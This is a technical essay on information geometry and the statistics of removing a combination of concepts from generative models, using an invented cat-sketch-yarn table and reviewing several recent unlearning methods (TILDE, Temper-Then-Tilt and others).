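*Notes on information geometry and evolutionary processes* (Toussaint, 2018) explains the *mixed coordinates* introduced by Shun'ichi Amari. For a chosen number k, they describe a distribution by all its margins for up to k concepts and by the θ coefficients for interactions among more than k. With k = 1, the coordinates are the single-concept margins and all the interactions, as in the theorem. With three concepts and k = 2, they are the three single margins, the three pairwise margins and θ₁₂₃.

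Margins and interactions in such a system are orthogonal, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence splits into separate contributions. The yarn table's divergence from the independent table with the same single margins is 0.126 nats, of which 0.093 comes from the pairwise interactions and 0.033 from the three-way interaction.

Keeping all the pairwise margins leaves a single number free, and the cells can then move in only one way. Take two cells that differ in one concept, such as "cat, sketch and yarn" and "cat and sketch only". Their sum is the pairwise margin for cat and sketch, which has to stay the same, so whatever one cell loses the other must gain. The same goes for every pair of cells that differ in one concept. For cells without a cat or without a sketch, the sum is an entry such as "cat but no sketch", which the single and pairwise margins also determine. Since one can get from any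 cell to any other by changing one concept at a time, all eight cells move by the same amount d, and the sign flips at each step:

| Number of the three concepts present | Change in each such cell |
|---|---|
| 3 | −d |
| 2 | +d |
| 1 | −d |
| 0 | +d |

Deleting the triple would require d = 0.01. But "yarn only" also has to fall by d, and it starts at 0.005, so its probability would become negative. No edit of this model can therefore delete the triple and keep all the pairwise margins.

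The reason is easier to see in the yarn images alone, which make up 6.5% of the output. Cats appear in 4 of those 6.5 percentage points and sketches make up 3. These add up to 7, so sketches of cats with yarn must make up at least 0.5 percentage points. Uhler and Richards give the general bound, in which the probability of all three concepts together is at least P(1 and 3) + P(2 and 3) − P(3), and the same holds if concept 3 trades places with concept 1 or 2. That probability is also at most the smallest pairwise margin, so here it can range from 0.005 to 0.03.

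Within that range, θ₁₂₃ rises steadily with the triple, from minus infinity at the lower end to plus infinity at the upper end, for the same reason that the odds ratio of two concepts rises with their overlap. Making the interaction more negative therefore lowers the triple toward 0.005 but never below it.

Setting the interaction to zero makes matters worse for the provider. The triple has to rise by about 0.0134:

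| Image contains | Original | θ₁₂₃ = 0 | Smallest possible triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, sketch and yarn | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Cat and sketch only | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Cat and yarn only | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Sketch and yarn only | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| Cat only | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.045 |
| Sketch only | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.035 |
| Yarn only | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0 |
| None of them | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.820 |

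In the middle column, the odds ratio between cats and sketches is about 3.9 both with and without yarn, so the three-way interaction is gone, but sketches of cats with yarn have more than doubled. An engineer who took "remove the three-way interaction" literally would have increased what the provider wanted to remove.

The same argument works for k concepts when all the margins for fewer than k of them stay fixed. Each of the 2ᵏ cells changes by d, and half of them decrease, so removing one image with the full combination means changing at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ images: two for a pair, four for a triple and eight for a combination of four.

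Evaluators will often track more concepts than the target interaction involves. *Information Decomposition on Structured Space* (Sugiyama, Nakahara and Tsuda, 2016) shows how to reset one interaction by searching over a single number, while every other margin stays the same. The reset changes only cells whose concepts all belong to the target set. For example, if a fourth detector tracked hats, resetting the interaction between cats, sketches and yarn would not change the number of images with hats. The number of sketches of cats with yarn and a hat would also stay the same, and changing it would need a separate edit.

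### Three different promises

A provider who promises that "the rest will stay as it was" could mean at least three things:

- Keeping single-concept margins means that cats, sketches and yarn each stay as common as before. Any pair can still become rarer.
- Keeping pairwise margins means that each pair also stays as common as before. In the yarn model this rules out deleting the triple.
- Keeping pairwise interactions means that θ₁₂, θ₁₃ and θ₂₃ stay the same. On its own, this says nothing about how common anything is.

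The difference is large even when the edit to the three-way interaction is the same. Setting θ₁₂₃ to zero in the yarn table has these results:

| What stays fixed | Probability of the triple afterwards |
|---|---|
| Single and pairwise margins | 0.023 |
| Single margins and pairwise interactions, in 0/1 coding | 0.061 |
| Single margins and pairwise interactions, in ±1 coding | 0.011 |
| All lower coefficients in 0/1 coding, but no margins | 0.60 |

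In the last row, three in five images would be sketches of cats with yarn. The two middle rows differ because "pairwise interaction" means something different in each coding. With 0 and 1, θ₁₂ describes the association between cats and sketches only in images without yarn. With −1 and +1, the corresponding coefficient averages the log odds ratios with and without yarn, which here nearly cancel out. The three-way coefficient changes only by a factor of 8, so people who use different codings will agree on whether it is zero but still get different tables when they remove it. A promise about pairwise interactions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the coding. Pairwise margins don't depend on the coding, and they are closer to what a user would notice.

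One drawback of pairwise margins is that an engineer can't choose them freely. For example, three concepts that each appear in half of all images can't all avoid one another, because the first two would already fill every image. *Smoothness of marginal log-linear parameterizations* (2014) describes Bergsma and Rudas as asking what one must add to a given set of margins to rebuild the full distribution. The answer affects which numbers an engineer can set separately. The ordinary log-linear coefficients can take any values, but *Parameterizations and fitting of bi-directed graph models to categorical data* (2008) notes that this fails for more than two variables if one measures each interaction within its own margin, such as by taking the odds ratio for cats and sketches from their pairwise table. Some combinations of values then match no distribution. An edit that keeps the model's existing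 pairwise margins avoids this problem, because the original table already has those margins, but an edit that aims at new ones may have an impossible target.

To delete the triple from the yarn model, the provider has to change the single or pairwise margins by at least 0.005 in total. For example, it could lower the probability of yarn sketches from 0.030 to 0.025, or raise the overall probability of yarn from 0.065 to 0.070. Either change leaves the other single and pairwise margins as they were, but it also reduces the probability of "yarn only" to zero.

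Two other ways of deleting the triple keep θ₁₂, θ₁₃ and θ₂₃ in 0/1 coding, which is possible because none of these coefficients uses p₁₁₁:

| | Cat | Sketch | Yarn | Cat and sketch | Cat and yarn | Sketch and yarn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Deletion, keeping single margins | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Deletion and rescaling | 0.111 | 0.091 | 0.056 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

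Preserving each concept's margin recovers some of the lost pairs, but yarn sketches still become about a fifth rarer. An evaluator who checked only how often each concept appears would miss the problem in the middle row.

### When some cells are already empty

The theorem assumes that every cell is positive. This assumption fails if a model never produces some combination of concepts, or if an edit meant to reduce a cell to zero succeeds.

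When a cell is empty, the first problem is with the coefficients, because zero has no logarithm. If the triple is the only empty cell, θ₁₂₃ is minus infinity in 0/1 coding and the other coefficients stay finite. In ±1 coding, every coefficient depends on every cell, so all of them become infinite. If the numerator and denominator of θ₁₂₃ each contain an empty cell, θ₁₂₃ is undefined.

When some cells are empty, Geenens and colleagues describe the rest of the dependence with odds ratios that avoid those cells. Empty cells also limit the possible margins. Rescaling can't fill them, so a table keeps its nucleus only if its margins suit the pattern of zeros. If a model never draws cat sketches, for instance, the margins for cats and sketches can't add up to more than 1. Raising both to one half, as the discrete copula requires, also empties the "neither" cell. Geenens's earlier essay accepts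 such a table as a limiting case and shows that no copula exists when the empty cells form too large a block. A simple test can determine whether a copula exists for two variables, but no comparably simple rule is known for three or more, and Geenens and colleagues check each pattern with a linear program.

Empty cells can also make it impossible to remove an interaction while keeping the pairwise margins. Suppose a model never produces all three concepts together, and its prompts always ask for at least one of them, so p₁₁₁ and p₀₀₀ are both zero. By the alternating-sign rule, one of these cells must fall whenever the other rises. Neither can fall below zero, so no other table has the same pairwise margins, and no table with those margins has θ₁₂₃ = 0. If only p₁₁₁ were zero, it could still rise, and the problem would not occur.

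Statisticians met this difficulty when fitting log-linear models to data. Fienberg and Rinaldo (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models*, show that a positive fitted table exists only if the observed margins lie strictly inside a certain cone, whose shape depends on which interactions the model allows. *Polyhedral conditions for the nonexistence of the MLE for hierarchical log-linear models* likewise traces the failure to margins on the cone's boundary. When the margins lie on the boundary, a unique best-fitting table still matches them, but some of its cells must be zero, and the data can't determine some of the coefficients. Fienberg and Rinaldo warned that, with nearly all the software then available, the only signs of this problem were failure to converge, slow convergence or instability.

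A combination may have a count of zero in a sample because it can never occur, as in Sugiyama and colleagues' example of a male patient with ovarian cancer, or because the sample missed it by chance. "Yarn only" does occur in the invented model, but a sample of 100 images would miss it about 61% of the time. Albers and colleagues, who had 45 trials per condition, added a small positive number to their probability estimates to keep them away from zero. This makes the coefficients finite, but their size then depends on the number added. If the "yarn only" cell is empty, adding 0.5 to the count instead of 0.01 raises the estimate of θ₁₂₃ by about 3.9 through that cell alone, which is most of the true coefficient's size.

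## The smallest change that removes an association

With three or more concepts, many tables can satisfy the same constraints on the margins, and many image distributions can produce the same table. Statisticians usually choose the distribution closest to the original. The standard measure of closeness is asymmetric, so which edit is smallest can depend on the direction in which it is measured.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and the I-projection

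Let p be the original distribution and q the edited one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is

D(q ‖ p) = Σ_x q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

In the two-concept table of cats and sketches, cat sketches make up 2% of the output. Deleting them and rescaling multiplies every other cell by 1/0.98, so log(q/p) is the same for every remaining image and the divergence is −log 0.98, or about 0.020 nats. Each image from the edited model therefore raises the log odds of "edited" over "original" by about 0.020 nats, and 50 images multiply the odds by about 2.7.

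The divergence isn't symmetric. D(q ‖ p) averages over what the edited model produces, and it is infinite if q can produce something that p never did. D(p ‖ q) averages over what the original produced, and it is infinite if q never produces something that p did. This makes a large difference for a zero target:

| Edit to the cat table | D(edited ‖ original) | D(original ‖ edited) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence target, margins held | 0.013 | 0.017 |
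| Deletion and rescaling | 0.020 | infinite |
| Zero target, margins held | 0.028 | infinite |

Only the first direction can rank the two ways of getting rid of cat sketches. Keeping both margins costs 0.028 nats instead of 0.020.

The *I-projection* of p onto a set of distributions is the member q of that set that minimises D(q ‖ p), with the edited distribution as the first argument. *Copula-like inference for discrete bivariate distributions with rectangular supports* (Kojadinovic and Martini, 2023) restates Imre Csiszár's 1975 result that there is exactly one I-projection if the set is closed and convex and at least one of its members is zero wherever p is zero. Fixing a margin or emptying a cell gives a set of this kind, but requiring independence gives a set that isn't convex, because a mixture of two independent tables is usually not independent.

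For two concepts, the margins and the overlap determine the table, and the I-projection also determines which images fill each cell. The divergence between two image distributions is the divergence between their tables plus an average of the divergences within the cells, and that average is zero if the images in each cell keep their relative proportions. Under the zero target, the closest edit therefore makes sketches of houses and sketches of dogs more common by the same factor, 5/3.

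### Iterative proportional fitting

Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) computes an I-projection onto a set of margins by correcting one margin at a time:

new cell = old cell × target margin / current margin

Correcting the second margin disturbs the first, so the steps repeat in cycles until all the margins are close enough to their targets.

Researchers have invented the procedure several times. Kruithof used it in 1937 to calculate telephone traffic, and Deming and Stephan used it in 1940 to adjust census tables. Deming and Stephan thought it minimised a chi-square statistic, but Stephan later reported that it doesn't. Economists know it as the RAS method and computer scientists as Sinkhorn's algorithm. *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration* (Shi and Estep, 2026) uses it to fit the parameters of an epidemic model to Covid-19 data from 113 US counties.

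Suppose a provider wants to delete sketches of cats with yarn from the three-concept model and keep the margins for cats (0.12), sketches (0.10) and yarn (0.065). Running IPF on the original table would change nothing. The table already has those margins, so every factor is 1. Even with different targets, IPF would preserve the interactions of its starting table, since it only rescales by one concept at a time. The provider therefore has to edit the starting table first, by setting the triple to zero, and then run IPF to repair the margins:

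| Image contains | Start | Cat step | Sketch step | Yarn step | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, sketch and yarn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and sketch only | 0.0300 | 0.0327 | 0.0353 | 0.0351 | 0.0332 |
| Cat and yarn only | 0.0300 | 0.0327 | 0.0325 | 0.0358 | 0.0352 |
| Sketch and yarn only | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0216 | 0.0238 | 0.0242 |
| Cat only | 0.0500 | 0.0545 | 0.0541 | 0.0538 | 0.0516 |
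| Sketch only | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0431 | 0.0429 | 0.0426 |
| Yarn only | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 | 0.0056 |
| None of them | 0.8150 | 0.8150 | 0.8085 | 0.8033 | 0.8076 |
| *All cats* | 0.1100 | 0.1200 | 0.1219 | 0.1246 | 0.1200 |
| *All sketches* | 0.0900 | 0.0927 | 0.1000 | 0.1017 | 0.1000 |
| *All yarn* | 0.0550 | 0.0577 | 0.0590 | 0.0650 | 0.0650 |

The cells with a cat initially add up to 0.11 and their target is 0.12, so the first step multiplies each of them by 12/11. The cells without a cat already add up to their target of 0.88 and stay the same. The second step multiplies the sketch cells by 1.078 and all other cells by 0.992, which pushes the cat total slightly above its target. After one full cycle, the yarn margin is exact and the other two are too high. After three cycles, all the margins are within 0.0001 of their targets. Among images without yarn, the odds ratio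 between cats and sketches stays at 12.2 throughout.

If the provider also wants to keep the pairwise margins fixed, each step of IPF fits the table for one pair of concepts. The scaling factors then apply to pairs, so only the three-way interaction carries over from the starting table. The provider can remove that interaction by starting from a table without one, such as the uniform table with 0.125 in every cell. The three steps of the first cycle change the triple from 0.125 to 0.020, then 0.013, then 0.027, and it converges to the 0.023 from the previous section. These pairwise margins are incompatible with an empty triple, so IPF never converges if it starts from one.

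Loukas and Chung (2022), in *Categorical Distributions of Maximum Entropy under Marginal Constraints*, always start from the uniform table. The limit is then the maximum-entropy distribution, the one closest to uniform among those with the required margins. In their worked example, with three yes-or-no features and 100 records, one cell starts at 0.125, about 16% below its limit of 0.149, and is within 3% of that limit after one cycle.

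Loukas and Chung note that when fitting starts from a uniform table, any association that the fitted margins don't determine ends up with an odds ratio of 1. An engineer who fitted only the single margins this way would make all the concepts independent, including pairs that nobody wanted to separate. Starting from the original table and changing only the unwanted association avoids this, if the engineer knows the original table well enough. Loukas and Chung tested how much data that requires, using records of 392,454 visits to US emergency departments, described by five features. With samples of fewer than about 20,000 records, a model fitted to pairwise margins was closer to the full data on average than one that also included three-way margins, because small samples contain little evidence about three-way interactions.

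For two-variable tables, IPF converges if and only if some table has the target margins and is zero wherever the starting table is zero. Kojadinovic and Martini give a test for this that compares each block of zeros with the target margins. If the only zero is the cell for cat sketches, the test reduces to P(cat) ≤ P(not a sketch), which is also the limit set by the Fréchet bounds.

### A penalty and a correction for each concept

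One can also derive the form of the solution directly. Let c(x) be 1 if image x contains a cat and 0 otherwise, and let s(x) do the same for sketches, so that c(x)s(x) is 1 only for cat sketches. The problem is to minimise D(q ‖ p) while giving the average of c(x)s(x) a chosen value and keeping the averages of c(x) and s(x) at their original values. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint: λ for the conjunction, μ_c for cats, μ_s for sketches and ν for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives

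log [q(x) / p(x)] + 1 + λ c(x)s(x) − μ_c c(x) − μ_s s(x) + ν = 0

and therefore

q(x) = p(x) exp[−λ c(x)s(x) + μ_c c(x) + μ_s s(x)] / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The edit multiplies each original probability by an exponential factor that contains a penalty on the conjunction and a correction for each protected concept.

The corrections cancel out of the odds ratio, so only the penalty changes it, dividing it by exp(λ). For the independence target, λ is log 7.25 ≈ 1.98, and the corrections multiply cats by 1.21 and sketches by 1.53, relative to images with neither. For the zero target, λ is infinite, and the two factors are 1.28 and 1.71. IPF finds these factors without calculus, since the product of all its cat steps converges to exp(μ_c).

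A simpler edit leaves out the corrections and only penalises the conjunction. With the same λ of 1.98, the odds ratio still falls to 1, but P(cat) drops from 0.10 to 0.084 and P(sketch) from 0.05 to 0.033. This is still the smallest change that reaches its level of cat sketches, because its constraints don't include the margins. Holding pairwise margins fixed as well requires a correction for each protected pair.

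### How the costs add up

When the constraints are linear, as they are for margins and empty cells, the divergence obeys a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If q* is the I-projection of p onto the constraint set, then every q in the set satisfies

D(q ‖ p) = D(q ‖ q*) + D(q* ‖ p)

provided that q* is zero only where every member of the set with finite divergence from p is zero too. Shi and Estep prove the identity for each step of IPF. The ratio q*/p depends only on quantities that the constraint fixes, so the average of log(q*/p) is the same under q as under q*, and the rest is rearrangement.

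This splits the divergence for the zero target into two parts. If we ignore the margins, the closest table with no cat sketches is the one from deletion and rescaling, at 0.020 nats. Restoring the margins adds 0.008, for a total of 0.028. In the yarn model, deletion contributes 0.0101 nats and restoring the three single margins adds only 0.0011, even though yarn sketches remain about a fifth rarer. A small divergence can therefore accompany a large relative change in something uncommon.

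*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) uses the same split for image classifiers. If a classifier gave probability f to a label it must now never use, removing the label adds −log(1 − f) to the divergence, regardless of which labels receive the freed probability.

The identity also helps explain why IPF works. Each step reduces the distance to any table that meets all the targets by the size of the step. That distance is finite at the start, so the steps must shrink towards zero. Shi and Estep note that shrinking steps alone don't prove convergence. Csiszár proved it for finite tables.

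Mutual information has a similar interpretation. It is the divergence D(p ‖ p_c p_s), where p_c p_s is the independent table with the same margins as p, and for the cat table it is 0.017 nats. For any other independent table, with margins a and b,

D(p ‖ ab) = mutual information + D(p_c ‖ a) + D(p_s ‖ b)

The last two terms vanish only if a and b are the original margins. Mutual information is therefore the size of the smallest change that makes the concepts independent, measured over the original model's outputs. In this direction, the smallest change keeps the margins even without a constraint requiring it.

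Minimising D(q ‖ p) over independent tables changes the margins. The minimising table has a divergence of about 0.011 nats, compared with 0.013 for the independent table that keeps the margins. In the minimising table, cats fall from 10% of images to about 9.0% and sketches from 5% to about 4.0%. Keeping the margins requires adding them as constraints.

### Unlearning methods that minimise a divergence

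Several recent unlearning methods solve problems of this kind, though none of them holds the margins of component concepts. The closest match is a method for image generators from George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*. They argue that one should define the distribution a model ought to have after unlearning before choosing how to train it. For each prompt y, they look for new output probabilities q(x | y) that minimise

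Σ_y π(y) D(q(· | y) ‖ p(· | y))

where π is the prompt distribution. The constraint is that the average of a "forget energy" E(x), which measures how strongly an image shows the unwanted concept, must stay below a chosen limit. The solution is

q(x | y) = p(x | y) exp[−β E(x)] / Z(y)

which has a penalty but no corrections. Images with zero energy keep their proportions relative to one another under each prompt.

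George and colleagues compute the energy with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The energy is zero below a threshold score and rises exponentially above it. They then train small add-on weights for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, to sample in proportion to the target. Another AI model judged whether each image showed the concept in question:

| Concepts removed | Forgetting | Related concepts | Unrelated concepts |
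|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Characters | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Styles | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The unedited model had an accuracy of 0.89. Accuracy on unrelated concepts therefore barely fell, while related ones, such as Impressionism after the removal of Van Gogh's style, lost more. The energy may explain some of that loss, because if CLIP scores an Impressionist painting above the Van Gogh threshold, even a perfect optimiser would make such paintings rarer. In the test on the cartoon character Pikachu, removing the threshold cut accuracy on related concepts from 0.76 to 0.08. Maximising a forgetting reward instead of using proportional sampling cut accuracy on unrelated concepts from 0.88 to 0.33.

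George and colleagues also measured the divergence in both directions between the edited model and one retrained without the concept. TILDE had the lowest total of the methods they compared, averaging 130 over styles, while the next best averaged 138. But the accuracy scores only measure whether an image shows what its prompt asked for, so they would not reveal a fall in how often cats appear in general. The method fixes π, the share of requests of each kind, but this is not a concept margin, because the model can draw fewer cats even when the same share of users ask for them.

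Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, compare three formulations. Each takes the original distribution p and an unwanted distribution r, and k is a number that depends on how strict the constraint is:

| Minimise | Constraint | Solution is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| D(q ‖ p) | D(q ‖ r) at least b | p^(1+k) / r^k |
| D(p ‖ q) | D(r ‖ q) at least b | p − k r |
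| D(q ‖ p) | average of r(x) under q at most ε | p exp(−k r) |

If r puts all its probability on cat sketches in the cat table, the second and third solutions shrink that cell and rescale the other three in proportion, so the marginal probabilities of cats and of sketches both fall. The second solution can't empty the cell, because D(p ‖ q) would become infinite.

The first solution can do more damage because it raises the original probabilities to a power greater than one. Suppose r gives 97% to cat sketches and 1% to each of the other cells, and k is 1. Cats then fall from 10% of images to less than 1%, even though r gives only 1% to cat photographs. Khalafi and colleagues saw a related effect in a toy distribution with three peaks. When they removed one peak, the first formulation pushed the two they wanted to keep further from it, while the third formulation didn't.

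One of their experiments comes close to removing a combination. It used Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for "cowboy" as the distribution to keep and its images for "horse" as the one to avoid, so the edit should produce cowboys without horses. For the same reduction in horse content, the third formulation stayed closer to the original cowboy images than an earlier erasure method did. The retention scores compare only cowboy images before and after the edit, so they don't measure how often horses appear in other images.

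Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues show that the smallest change can give different results from retraining. They trained an image classifier without any pictures of automobiles, and it labelled most automobiles as trucks. Deleting the automobile label from an existing classifier and rescaling the other probabilities shifts too little probability to trucks. So they minimise D(q ‖ p) over the remaining labels with an added constraint on the average similarity to the forgotten class. The new probabilities are then proportional to p(y) exp(β s_y), where s_y is the similarity of label y to the forgotten class.

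They tested the result by training a simple detector for the nearest remaining class and counting how often it accepted images of the forgotten one. When the forgotten class was automobiles, the truck detector accepted 90% of automobile images with retrained models, 84% with their method and less than 20% with several earlier methods. The added constraint deliberately makes the model more likely to label these images as trucks, so the method changes the frequencies of related labels.

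In language models, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, aim for the distribution p_r of the data to be kept. They use Bayes' rule:

p_r(z) ∝ p(z) × P(keep | z)

The original model provides the first factor and a small classifier estimates the second. Training minimises the classifier's error, with no separate constraint on the text that the model produces. Block and colleagues prove that the resulting divergence from p_r is at most δ / (1 − γ), where δ is the classifier's excess error and γ is the share of data to forget. But this bound doesn't rule out leaks, because a model may give a memorised passage such a high probability that a small classifier error leaves much of that probability in place. To counter this, Block and colleagues first flatten the original distribution by raising its probabilities to the power 1/T.

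If the data to forget are all the cat sketches, a perfect classifier without flattening gives exactly the same table as deletion and rescaling. Flattening makes rare things more common, which distorts the margins in the opposite direction. With T = 2 applied to the four cells, P(cat) rises from 0.10 to about 0.20 and P(sketch) from 0.05 to about 0.12.

Their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B show a similar split between quality and probability. The task was to forget 5% of 200 fictitious authors. The method scored 0.91 on a test of similarity to a retrained model, and the best alternative scored 0.79. For the authors the model was supposed to remember, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell only from 0.995 to 0.983, but the average probability it gave to the correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.42.

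Allouah and colleagues constrain divergences from two reference populations, and edit the training data instead of the model. They try to delete as few examples as possible. For a classifier of ten kinds of object, they ranked the cat pictures by how far they were from the other classes and how typical they were of cats. With this ranking, they had to delete 50% of the cat pictures to halve the accuracy on cats, compared with 80% when they deleted at random, and accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 82%. Their preservation constraint protects a whole reference population, so it protects a concept's frequency only if that frequency is already right in the reference population.

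*Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses "marginal information" to mean the extra information that the data to forget add to the data to keep, which is unrelated to the margins of a table.

### Adding the missing constraints

To make TILDE hold the margins for cats and sketches, one would add two constraints to its optimisation problem:

Σ_y π(y) Q(cat | y) = Σ_y π(y) P(cat | y)

Σ_y π(y) Q(sketch | y) = Σ_y π(y) P(sketch | y)

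where P and Q are probabilities under the original and edited models. The same derivation as before then gives

q(x | y) = p(x | y) exp[−β E(x) + μ_c c(x) + μ_s s(x)] / Z(y)

The multipliers β, μ_c and μ_s are the same for every prompt, and only Z(y) varies. The energy also has to respond only to the conjunction, and be zero for cat photographs and sketches of houses. CLIP may not be reliable enough for this. George and colleagues say that highly compositional concepts may need a stronger measure, such as several vision-language models used together or a classifier trained for the task.

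An engineer can't calculate μ_c and μ_s by summing over all possible images, but could estimate them by sampling. μ_c should go up if the edited model draws too few cats and down if it draws too many. Khalafi and colleagues use a similar procedure for their own constraints, alternating between training the model and adjusting the multipliers according to how far the model is from meeting each constraint.

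Methods that take a reference distribution need a different change. In the framework of Allouah and colleagues, one could use the IPF result as the population to preserve, instead of the original data without the unwanted examples. The tolerance ε would have to be small. For the cat table, plain deletion gives a table only 0.008 nats from the one with the right margins, so any larger tolerance would allow the fall in margins that the constraint was meant to prevent.

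Even if the target distribution is correct, a network may not be able to reach it. Khalafi and colleagues expect a large gap between the ideal distribution and the trained model when the constraints are aggressive, the concepts are highly entangled, the target requires a sharp drop in probability, or training adjusts only a few parameters. Emptying a conjunction requires such a drop because it reduces the conjunction's probability to zero.

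The two added constraints also hold only on average over π. Cats could become much rarer under some prompts, as long as they became more common under others.

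## Why the answer depends on the prompt

Because constraints on averages leave individual prompts free to change, a promise that "the parts stay intact" needs a more exact meaning. With P(· | y) and Q(· | y) again as the original and edited models' distributions of images for prompt y, the promise could refer to any of these:

- *Averaged margins:* cats and sketches each make up the same share of all output as before, for a stated π.
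- *Prompt margins:* Q(cat | y) = P(cat | y) and Q(sketch | y) = P(sketch | y) for every prompt y.
- *Part-prompt behaviour:* on prompts that name only one of the two concepts, Q(· | y) stays close to P(· | y) as a whole, including what the images look like.

An edit that preserves the marginal distributions for each prompt also preserves their average across prompts, because averaging uses the same numbers and weights. We can't infer how a model responds to a prompt for a cat sketch from how it responds to prompts that ask only for a cat or only for a sketch.

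### A prompt that asks for both

Suppose the prompt is "a sketch of a cat", and the original model includes a cat with probability 0.95 and produces a sketch with probability 0.95. The probability of a cat sketch is then at least 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90, by the lower Fréchet bound from Uhler and Richards.

If an edit cuts the probability of a cat sketch to 0.01, then 99% of the images must lack at least one of the two concepts. The two margins can then add up to at most 1.01. They added up to 1.90 before, so together they must fall by at least 0.89. The developer can only choose how to divide the loss:

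| Usual response to "a sketch of a cat" | P(cat) | P(sketch) | Combined fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Sketch of something else | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Even mix of the two | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.89 |
| Refusal every time | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |

So no edit can keep the prompt margins on the prompts where it is most needed. An independence target doesn't help either. If two independent concepts each occur with probability 0.95, they occur together with probability 0.9025, so a model can meet the target on this prompt and still draw a cat sketch about 90% of the time.

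An edit can preserve the marginals averaged over all prompts, but only if the concepts it removes from some images appear more often in others. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 50 ask for a cat sketch, 100 for a cat, 50 for a sketch of something else and 800 for neither. The original model draws each requested concept 95% of the time and never adds an unrequested cat or sketch. If the edited model answers the 50 cat-sketch requests with cat photographs, it produces 47.5 fewer sketches on average.

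The 50 requests for other sketches can supply at most 2.5 more sketches, since 47.5 of them already produce one. The 100 cat requests can supply at most 5 without creating new cat sketches, because only 5 of those images lack a cat. The other 37 have to come from the 800 people who asked for neither a cat nor a sketch. About one in 22 of them would get a sketch when they had asked for something else, such as a photograph of a house.

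### Prompts that name one part

The same arithmetic barely constrains a prompt such as "a cat". If 95% of its images contain a cat and 2% are sketches, the lower bound on the share of cat sketches is zero. Even if all of those sketches show cats, deleting them and rescaling only lowers P(cat) from 0.95 to about 0.949. So in principle an edit can leave part prompts almost unchanged whatever it does to the combined prompt, though this arithmetic doesn't show whether a network can treat the two so differently.

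Researchers who erase concepts from image models usually state a separate goal for each class of prompts. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) requires that prompts with the target's words yield no visible trace of it, prompts with similar words keep roughly their original output distribution, and unrelated prompts keep their image quality and diversity. The last condition is weaker than the second, since a model could draw fewer sketches on unrelated prompts and still produce good, varied images.

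Nie and colleagues apply the idea to combinations. Let D(y) measure how far the edited model's noise predictions differ from the original's on prompt y, early in the denoising process, when the main structures of the image form. For a combination m with parts c₁, …, c_k, they minimise

α exp[−D(m)] + (1 − α) exp[D(c₁) + … + D(c_k)]

The first term falls as the edited model departs from the original on the combined prompt, and the second grows if it departs on a prompt for one of its parts. This loss doesn't specify what the model should draw instead of the combination. *SELECT* (2025) describes a common type of objective that does, by steering the target concept towards a chosen *anchor* concept and penalising changes on other concepts. With cat photographs as the anchor for cat sketches, the intended result would be the first row of the table above.

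Part-prompt behaviour depends on which prompts count as naming only one part, and a prompt's words are an unreliable guide to this. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou et al., 2026) deals with prompts that name something to erase alongside something to keep. If the target is "mammal", a method that looks for similar words can miss "a poodle running in the park" or wrongly find a mammal in "baseball bat". By the same reasoning, a search for the words "cat" and "sketch" could miss "a charcoal drawing of a kitten" and wrongly flag "a cat asleep beside a framed sketch", which doesn't ask for a sketch of a cat.

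Dai and colleagues also describe a failure in which using an earlier method to erase cars from "a blue car next to a dog" can produce a blue dog. Detectors for "blue" and "dog" would both still fire, so the margins of those two concepts would look intact on that prompt, and frequencies alone would not reveal the failure.

### Two prompts in one table

Pooling prompts can also create an association that doesn't exist within any single prompt. Suppose half of all requests read "a page from a pet illustrator's notebook" and the other half read "a picture for a calendar". Cats and sketches each appear with probability 0.8 on the notebook prompt and 0.1 on the calendar prompt, and they are independent within each prompt.

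| | Both | Cat only | Sketch only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook prompt | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Calendar prompt | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Pooled | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.425 | 8.8 |

The pooled odds ratio is 0.325 × 0.425 / 0.125² ≈ 8.8. Eight ninths of the images with a cat come from the notebook prompt, where sketches are common, but only two elevenths of the images without a cat do. As a result, 72% of cat images are sketches, compared with 23% of the others. An observer who knows that an image contains a cat can infer which prompt probably produced it, and the prompt predicts the style.

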